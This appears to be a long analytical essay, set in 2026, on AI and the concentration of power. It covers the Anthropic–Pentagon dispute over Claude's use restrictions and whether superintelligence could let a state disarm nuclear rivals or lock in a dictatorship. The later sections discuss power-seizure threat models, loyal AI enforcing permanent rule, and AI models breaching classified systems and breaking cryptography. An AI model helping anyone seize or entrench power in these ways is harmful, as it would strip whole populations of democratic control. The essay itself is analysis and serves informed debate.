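On February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The supply chain risk label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments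 (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

The department had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and it was still discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

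On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court had declined to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. That order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), accepted that Anthropic's refusal of the two uses had led to the designation.

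Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

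The government has a strong democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the department, said that a company can decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier but objected to the punishment.

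The case shows that a company can refuse the government and that a judge can rule against the president on national security. But Lin ruled six months after Trump's order, and six months could be a very long time during an intelligence explosion. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so Anthropic's refusal alone could not prevent either use.

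Anthropic also could not have enforced its restrictions, which existed only in the contract. The California court found that the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use. If the department had secretly broken the terms, Anthropic might never have known. But the dispute was about who decides how the department may use Claude, and it isn't evidence that the department planned mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

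### Who controls Anthropic

When Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public, it disclosed who would make its decisions. Fortune reported that month that public shareholders would have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

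Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing this vote. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

This structure makes it harder for investors to force Anthropic to abandon restrictions that cost it money, as the two in its military contract did. It also divides control between the trustees and the founders, so Amodei can't outvote everyone else. But if Anthropic built superintelligence, seven founders and a few trustees, none of them chosen by voters or elected officials, would have great influence over a technology that affects everyone.

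Outsiders also can't learn much from voting rights about who could misuse the model, because an executive would need access to it rather than a majority of the shares. They would have to know who can change Claude's training, whether anyone can use a version without its usual rules, and who reads the records. Amodei's plan to let outside evaluators work inside laboratories could help answer those questions if the evaluators are allowed to examine what executives do.

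### AI and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. According to Newsweek, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Fox News reported that the military confirmed it was using advanced AI tools but said humans made the final decisions.

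One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

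A thousand targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, so this rate is not evidence of how long anyone spent on the school. But human approval may be a weak safeguard at that pace, because a person approving a long list of targets that a machine helped choose may have little time, or little independent information, to reject one. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have applied if a human approved the strike.

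The evidence does not establish that AI caused the deaths, since outdated intelligence has led people to bomb the wrong buildings in many earlier wars. The strike was not an attempt to seize power either, but it matters for democratic control because, almost nine months after the war began, the public had no official explanation of a strike that killed about 120 children, and neither did the head of the company whose model the system reportedly used. Congress and the courts would find it even harder to uncover a secret misuse of AI that left no visible damage.

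## Whether superintelligence would let one state conquer others

Aschenbrenner, the supporters of deterrence by sabotage and some supporters of a ban all base their arguments on the idea that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the rest. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to dominate the world completely. Delaney uses it to mean unrivalled dominance in which the holder greatly outmatches its competitors militarily.

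"Conquer" can mean several things. A country might be able to destroy a rival's army but not make its government obey, or overthrow the government but not run the country afterwards.

Delaney also explains how a small lead might grow into a decisive one. Once one side has automated AI research, its AI improves faster and the gap widens. That side can then interfere with its rivals' AI projects and build up economic, industrial and finally military superiority, or invent "wonder weapons". Building up industry would take years. A wonder weapon could work much sooner, but nobody can yet say what it would be.

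### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main illustration in *Situational Awareness* is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which had had ample time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times as many troops against such defences, but the American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

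Aschenbrenner attributes this result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and sights that let tank crews see further at night and through dust. He concludes that a country can crush a large army without godlike weapons, and that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence about armies fighting in the open, but weaker evidence about conquest. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition spent months moving troops to the region and then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. It drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The United States overthrew him in 2003, but then spent years fighting an insurgency. The winning weapons also weren't new in 1991. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, so the US Air Force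 had almost ten years to produce it and train pilots.

### What a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If it took exactly a decade, progress would run ten times faster than normal, and the value of a lead would be

years of military progress = lead in years × speed-up

If progress ran ten times faster than normal, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of normal progress, about the gap in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would be worth only 20 months, and armies often fight with equipment much older than that. For a two-month lead to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run 120 times faster than normal, which would fit a century of progress into ten months.

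| Lead | Worth at ten times normal speed | Speed-up needed to make it worth 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 10 times |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 times |
| 6 months | 5 years | 40 times |
| 2 months | 20 months | 120 times |

If today's American lead is between six months and a year, it falls in the middle rows. The formula slightly overstates the leader's advantage because it leaves out the rival's progress. A rival working at normal speed for those two years would make two years of progress, so the gap would be 18 years rather than 20.

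A constant speed-up is a simplification. During an intelligence explosion, the leader might go from ten times normal speed to a hundred times within months, and a short lead then would matter much more than the same lead a year earlier. Aschenbrenner is describing this situation when he writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

### Factories, tests and training

A country has to build new weapons, test them and train people to use them, as well as invent them, so it gets the full value of a speed-up only if all these stages become faster. Suppose a hypothetical aircraft takes ten years, with four for research and design and six for testing, production and training. If AI cut the research and design time to zero but changed nothing else, the aircraft would still take six years, and the whole programme would be only 1.7 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would also require cutting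 the remaining six years to one, and a 120-fold speed-up would require going from the first sketch to a trained squadron in a month.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the physical work and build more robot factories. AI could also replace some tests with simulations, and fly the aircraft so that nobody had to train pilots. But simulations are only as accurate as the data they use, and people would have to build the first robot factories. A tenfold speed-up is conceivable on these assumptions, but a 120-fold one is hard to believe for physical hardware.

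The claim that superintelligence would let one state conquer others is easier to believe for software, since a country can copy a finished hacking tool as often as it likes. Aschenbrenner's examples of what a lead of a few months might provide mostly require little industry: hacking that shuts down an enemy's armed forces, limited drone swarms that threaten its leaders and their families, and biological weapons.

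In his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND researcher Mitre (2025) described two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks, might give a country a military advantage. AGI might suddenly produce a wonder weapon, which would favour whoever got it first. Or it might gradually change how countries fight, for example by making it easier to find enemy forces than to hide one's own, which would favour whoever adopted it best. Mitre thinks military history shows that adopting a technology usually matters more than inventing it.

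The other three problems Mitre named are that AGI might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, that it might act on its own, and that the race for it might cause a war. He didn't estimate how likely a wonder weapon was.

### What it takes to disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to conquest. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that nuclear deterrence matters more to the race than AGI. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker.

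Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably remove an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones to sneak into enemy territory and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival fired back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said they expect all three to remain very hard even with much better AI.

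*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large AI lead might be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent by the mid-2030s. Pimpale accepts that the attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy every silo before it fired, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' horror of using nuclear weapons. But the paper argues that nuclear arsenals have been protected so far because doing all this at once costs too much, and that AI could make it cheaper.

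The attacker is at a severe disadvantage because it must destroy everything at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all ten, the attacker needs a 99.9 percent chance against each. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

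The outcomes might not be independent. If every submarine of one type left the same kind of trace, a new sensor could reveal all of them, which would make complete success much more likely than calculated. But one effective countermeasure could also then hide them all.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are hard to find because they are quiet, the ocean is enormous, and seawater blocks radar. Navies mostly have to listen for them. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

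AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals from many sources. Sonar picks up a submarine's sound, magnetic detectors measure how its steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites can sometimes detect its wake on the surface. Pimpale imagines a large constellation of radar satellites, along with satellites that use pulses of light to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. The satellites would detect a submarine only from time to time, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

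Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could deploy enough drones. Most have limited endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances, and many of the sensors would have to sit in waters where an enemy could sabotage them. The country whose submarines were being hunted could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay close to home, where their countries' sensors can help protect them.

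Specialists disagree about whether missile submarines will stay hard to find. Gottemoeller (2021) argued that sensors everywhere, paired with the analysis of huge amounts of data, were making even submarines vulnerable. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian report, suggests that it may become impossible to keep missile submarines hidden, although an earlier work in the same series concluded that they would probably become less vulnerable. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, studied Chinese, Russian and American submarines and noted that new underwater technology can protect them as well as threaten them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick concluded that they will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

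Stefanick's twenty-year forecast is less reassuring if AI compresses decades of research into a few years. History also gives some reason for caution, since the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s better than people commonly realise. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the United States could never have found them all at once.

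### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide them under bridges and netting and in tunnels, and can move them at night or under cloud. AI looks better suited to finding these launchers than to finding submarines, because satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training the AI. AI could shrink the area in which a launcher might be hiding, and an attacker with enough warheads could then destroy the whole area.

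The defences can be simple. A country can build decoys, cover more roads with netting or drive its launchers faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. In a crisis it could also shoot at the satellites. MacDonald notes in *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the contest between hiding nuclear weapons and finding them is as old as the weapons. A lead in AI would not let the side searching for them win every time.

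Silos don't move, so the attacker knows where they are, but it needs an almost direct hit on each one before the defender fires. Pimpale expects better guidance to make those hits easier. Missiles fired from nearby submarines on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, which would leave the defender little time to react. But a government that feared such an attack could order its forces to fire as soon as its sensors indicated one, and a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

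### Missile defence and its cost

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy all of its enemy's weapons before they were launched. A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China arrives in less than half an hour and travels through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. It can also carry decoys that look like warheads on radar and heat sensors. AI could help distinguish the real warheads, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, and the other side has a strong reason to falsify that data.

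Aschenbrenner mentions the Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. The remaining 1 percent is about three missiles, which may do limited damage with conventional warheads but could destroy three cities with nuclear ones. A small country is also much easier to defend than a continent. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

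Pimpale's case depends on AI changing the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender could buy one for every missile at a tenth of what the rival spent. In a longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale stresses that the satellites, space-based interceptors and better guidance all rely on known technology.

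It is unclear whether AI could make aerospace equipment ten times cheaper. Pimpale examined the accounts of the space companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and making and delivering products 31 to 51 percent. If AI eliminated all spending except on making and delivering products, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold reduction would require AI to also cut the cost of making and delivering products by two-thirds to four-fifths.

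Pimpale thinks much of that cost also pays for office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for research and testing, spread over only a few units. Larger orders would lower the cost per unit, but people or robots would still have to assemble and launch tens of thousands of interceptors.

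The advantage also has to last. If Chinese AI is only months behind American AI, Chinese engineering will become cheaper only months after American engineering does, long before the United States could finish a giant constellation of satellites. Pimpale's argument therefore applies to a country that keeps a large lead for years, and much less to one that is briefly ahead. Even if the lead lasted, the rival could try to deliver weapons in other ways. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and a country could smuggle a small nuclear device across a border.

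### Command systems

An attacker could try to block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, protected by rock that AI won't weaken, and even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them.

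Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, and also the hardest to assess. An attack on warning systems or communications might delay retaliation while the attacker hunted submarines. But nuclear powers use separate networks and different software, and some of their systems are not digital. An intrusion that was detected could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

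The attacker can't rehearse on the real networks either, since a test could look like the start of a war. The weapons might also fire without orders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

Mitre uses "splendid first cyber strike" to mean a hacking attack so thorough that the victim can't hack back. This is narrower than disarming a nuclear power, because a country could succeed at it and still face nuclear missiles.

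### A strike that mostly works

An attack that destroyed 295 of a rival's 300 nuclear weapons would still leave five. Many academic theorists think such an attack would make little difference, because no gain is worth losing several cities. The American government has long held that reducing the damage matters. On that view, losing two cities is much better than losing 20, and a president who expected to lose only two could make more credible threats. If so, AI might shift the balance of power without making a perfect strike possible, by changing which side was more willing to risk war.

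Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. An attack on China or Russia might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than tens of millions, and leaders might find it easier to order. But those estimates assume the attack works. A leader would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a prediction from an AI system that nobody could fully test, knowing that the victim might have hidden a few weapons from it. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such a prediction without question.

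*The AI guys meet national security*, an early critique of Aschenbrenner, pointed out that under his argument, a country with superintelligence could strike first because it would be immune to nuclear attack. China's leaders would have good reason to fear that.

### How quickly rivals could respond

Most of the defences discussed above take time to build, so Winter-Levy compares how fast a country turns AI progress into military advantage with how fast its rivals protect their weapons. If the country moves faster than its rivals, there may be a dangerous period when it can do something they haven't yet prepared for.

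Rivals would notice if the United States filled the oceans with sensors or launched thousands of interceptors, but they might not notice if it used a better AI model to analyse images it already had. A small lead is most dangerous when used this way, because the country could locate more launchers without building anything. It would still need enough weapons to destroy the launchers it found, and enough confidence in the analysis to attack.

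Even an unsuccessful search for a decisive advantage could make war more likely. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might build more warheads, disperse its launchers or let junior officers order a launch. These steps would help protect its arsenal but increase the risk of its being used by mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk countries will take when adding AI to their nuclear forces.

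### From superiority to obedience

The United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. Its leaders didn't want another war and didn't expect the public to accept a surprise attack. That restraint is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a different government would behave. The early American arsenal was also small, so the United States could not have been sure of winning quickly.

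Greater wealth and better technology don't guarantee that a state can make others obey. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they can't make it give up its nuclear weapons. The United States also had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The Taliban had no nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence can't explain the defeat in Afghanistan.

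Superintelligence might make conquered countries easier to control by supplying the police, translators and administrators that occupying armies lack. A conqueror with millions of obedient robots would face fewer of the problems that defeated the Americans in Afghanistan, but it would still need factories to build the robots.

### The sceptics' case

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a more general reason for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on the models. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued this at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

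Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but doctors still need years of trials to learn whether the drugs are safe and effective. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform the trials, which institutions can do but a better model can't do by itself. They criticise AI executives for ignoring such obstacles when predicting a century of progress in a few years.

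They also question how quickly AI will improve itself. AI does best on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If AI can't choose good research questions, the intelligence explosion may be slower than its benchmark scores suggest.

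War seems to fit their account well. An army has to buy equipment, reorganise units, rewrite its doctrine and persuade commanders to trust a machine. It also faces an enemy trying to make everything fail, and it can't check in advance whether a disarming strike will work. Armies can change quickly when they have to, as both sides in Ukraine did with cheap drones, but after years of war neither side there has a decisive advantage.

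One argument that superintelligence could let a state conquer others is that some ways of gaining power depend on the tasks AI does best, those whose results are easy to check. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. In a few years AI has gone from solving school competition problems to helping a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it has also advanced quickly in hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

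In hacking, slow organisations can also help the attacker. A small team with a strong model can act without reforming an army, while the defenders have to update software in every hospital, power station and ministry. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare. Some of those companies sell protection against such attacks, but they would also lose a great deal if the attacks succeeded.

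Kapoor and colleagues could accept all this and still doubt that hacking leads to conquest. A country can recover from a power cut, and its missile submarines don't depend on the power grid. Their argument is stronger against the idea that superintelligence would quickly produce whole armies than against the idea that it would give one state a sudden advantage in cyberspace.

### Mythos and the classified systems

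Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the most dramatic report of such an advantage. He told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, that Anthropic's Mythos model had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

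An American official later gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the systems together, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

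The two accounts differ on whether Mythos got in. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and the official spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. Either result would be impressive, because intelligence agencies already spend heavily on finding such flaws themselves. The Next Web (2026) reported that Mythos had also found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

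But the agencies invited the test, and the public doesn't know how much access or information the testers gave Mythos. A foreign attacker would first have to reach networks that are largely cut off from the internet, then avoid being noticed. Nobody has said whether the test included nuclear command systems. The same model could also make American systems safer if the United States repairs the flaws it finds.

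Mythos may not have been far ahead of its rivals either. According to the Associated Press story, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in a letter that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to play down the danger, because they were asking the government to lift a directive against foreign nationals' use of the newest models. The directive had led Anthropic to switch those models off for all customers. If the letter was right, other countries could soon find and exploit flaws about as well.

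### The cryptographic discoveries

Cryptography protects military messages, bank transfers and software updates, so a country that could secretly break it would have a large advantage. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

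By December the findings did concern systems in use. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had always been there. The newer American standards rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. So the companies with the best information will need months to protect themselves, and other organisations will probably need longer.

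This is better evidence than the Mythos test that AI can discover something of strategic value that human experts had missed. But the companies haven't said which algorithms are affected or how much computing an attack would take, and an attack that is possible in theory may take too much computing to be practical. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent.

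Reading a rival's messages would not be enough to conquer it. In the Second World War, the Allies read a great deal of secret German communication for years and still had to defeat the German army. Broken cryptography could do more damage today, because an attacker might also forge orders or software updates, but a nuclear power could still retaliate through systems protected in other ways.

Two companies independently found weaknesses, which suggests that a third could soon do the same. They point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Any advantage from such a discovery would be greatest while the discovery was secret. The US government gave up part of that advantage to protect American systems when it publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, because China now knows it has reason to hurry too.

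## Whether superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent

A state that never conquered anyone could still use superintelligence against its own people. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order, defect or join a plot. *Situational Awareness* describes a future in which AI does their work. Millions of robots would police the population, AI systems loyal to the dictator would assess every citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detectors would expose the disloyal. Since the robots would obey one person, there would be "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". Anthropic argues more cautiously, in its paper on 2028, that authoritarian rule has been limited by "its dependence on human enforcers" and that powerful AI may remove that limit.

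In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik describes a case in which that dependence was fatal. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ordered his security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force, whereas an army of obedient robots would have continued. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and after a summary military trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

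### How dictators have fallen

Romania was not typical. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, a count that excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

| What removed the leader | Leaders | What obedient AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 (68%) | Plotters would have no troops, unless they controlled the AI |
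| Popular uprising | 32 (11%) | Crowds could no longer win over the soldiers |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 (10%) | The leader would have less need to give way |
| Assassination | 20 (7%) | Surveillance would make it harder |
| Foreign intervention | 16 (5%) | Little, unless AI also made the state stronger than its enemies |

The insiders came from the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces. Leonid Brezhnev, for example, replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

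The pattern has since changed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and counted every kind of exit, including elections and natural deaths. Military coups accounted for almost half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10 percent in the last decade of their data. The share of autocrats who left amid a revolt rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. They attribute part of this rise to social media, a technology that helped protesters by making it easier to organise and to see how many others were angry.

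A dictator's fall also does not necessarily end the dictatorship. Only 20 percent of dictators' exits between 1950 and 2012 led to democracy, compared with 45 percent of those after a revolt and 10 percent of those after a successful coup. If AI stopped coups, it would mostly keep one dictator from replacing another. Stopping revolts would prevent the kind of exit that has most often led to democracy, though few dictators have fallen that way.

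### Which routes AI would close

Insiders, uprisings and public pressure together account for 267 of Svolik's 303 cases, or 88 percent. Suppose a dictator has a 5 percent chance each year of being overthrown (an invented figure), and so lasts 20 years on average. If AI removed 88 percent of that risk, the yearly chance would fall to 0.6 percent and the average would rise to about 170 years. Since nobody lives that long, old age would become the main threat. The dictator's rule would still be far from permanent, because even a dictator who never aged would have only about a one in 400 chance of surviving for 1,000 years at that level of risk.

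Even without AI, some dictators have nearly eliminated the threat from insiders. Svolik calls them established autocrats, leaders with so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Their rule can still end in other ways. Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign invasion, Muammar Qaddafi fell to an uprising, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke. Obedient AI might have saved Qaddafi from the rebels, but it would not by itself have stopped the American army or prevented Stalin's death.

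Economic failure doesn't appear in the table because Svolik recorded who removed each leader, not why. Romanians had endured nearly a decade of severe shortages before they revolted. Robots don't eat, so a government that relied on them could survive more poverty than one that had to feed its soldiers. It would still need electricity, chips and spare parts.

The lie detectors would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 1,000 of a government's million officials are plotting against it, and a detector correctly identifies 99 percent of both plotters and loyal officials. It would catch 990 plotters but also accuse 9,990 loyal people, so only about 9 percent of the accused would be guilty. A dictator might not care about the injustice, but purging ten loyal officials for every plotter would still damage the government. Further tests could narrow the list, and the problem would shrink as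 AI replaced the officials.

### Succession and the theory of lock-in

If AI dealt with coups and revolts, the dictator would still have to find a successor. The economist Bryan Caplan considered this problem in a chapter, summarised on Econlib (2005), for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The main totalitarian regimes, which tried to control nearly every part of life, were short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao Zedong died. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years. Caplan asked whether such regimes were bound to be brief or had just been unlucky.

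He concluded that how long they lasted depended mainly on succession, and that the most dangerous technology would be anything that solved that problem. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000, according to an extract from the chapter published on Econlib (2008). He admitted that this estimate, made long before today's AI existed, involved a lot of guesswork.

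AI might remove a dictatorship's need for succession. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people can do would make it possible to lock in some feature of society, such as one party's rule, so that it could no longer be reversed from within. Their argument has three steps.

1. **Preserving the goals.** A written constitution can't explain what its authors would have thought about a new situation. An AI that had learned the founders' views in great detail could. The government could store copies in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep the data intact for millions of years.
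2. **Carrying them out.** AI systems would do all the work the regime needed to survive, so it would no longer depend on people with wishes of their own. If a system's goals might have drifted, the government could start a fresh copy of the original and ask it to judge.
3. **Defending them.** If the regime already had unchallenged military and economic power, it could produce enough loyal AI to watch everyone else and stop them from building a rival.

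Part of the second step is to have several systems vote on a decision. If each of three systems makes the wrong choice with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3p² − 2p³

When p is 1 percent, the result is about 0.03 percent. But copies of one model may share a flaw and so all make the same mistake. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest giving the copies different experiences, which would help only if the flaw wasn't there from the beginning. They consider the second step less certain than the other two, partly because alignment is still unsolved. They also stress that they are describing what would be possible, not what is likely.

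*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. This seems to contradict Caplan, but the estimate reflects a world in which coups, revolts and wars remove many dictators before old age can. If AI prevented most coups and revolts, ageing would end a larger share of dictatorships, so having a ruler that didn't age would make a much bigger difference.

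### Why a free rival abroad matters

Caplan thought totalitarian governments had to let their future leaders learn about the outside world to avoid falling behind free countries, but those leaders lost faith in the system when they saw that people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it "could permanently ignore the trade-off between stability and openness" (Caplan's chapter, quoted in the reading notes *Global Catastrophic Risks by Nick Bostrom*).

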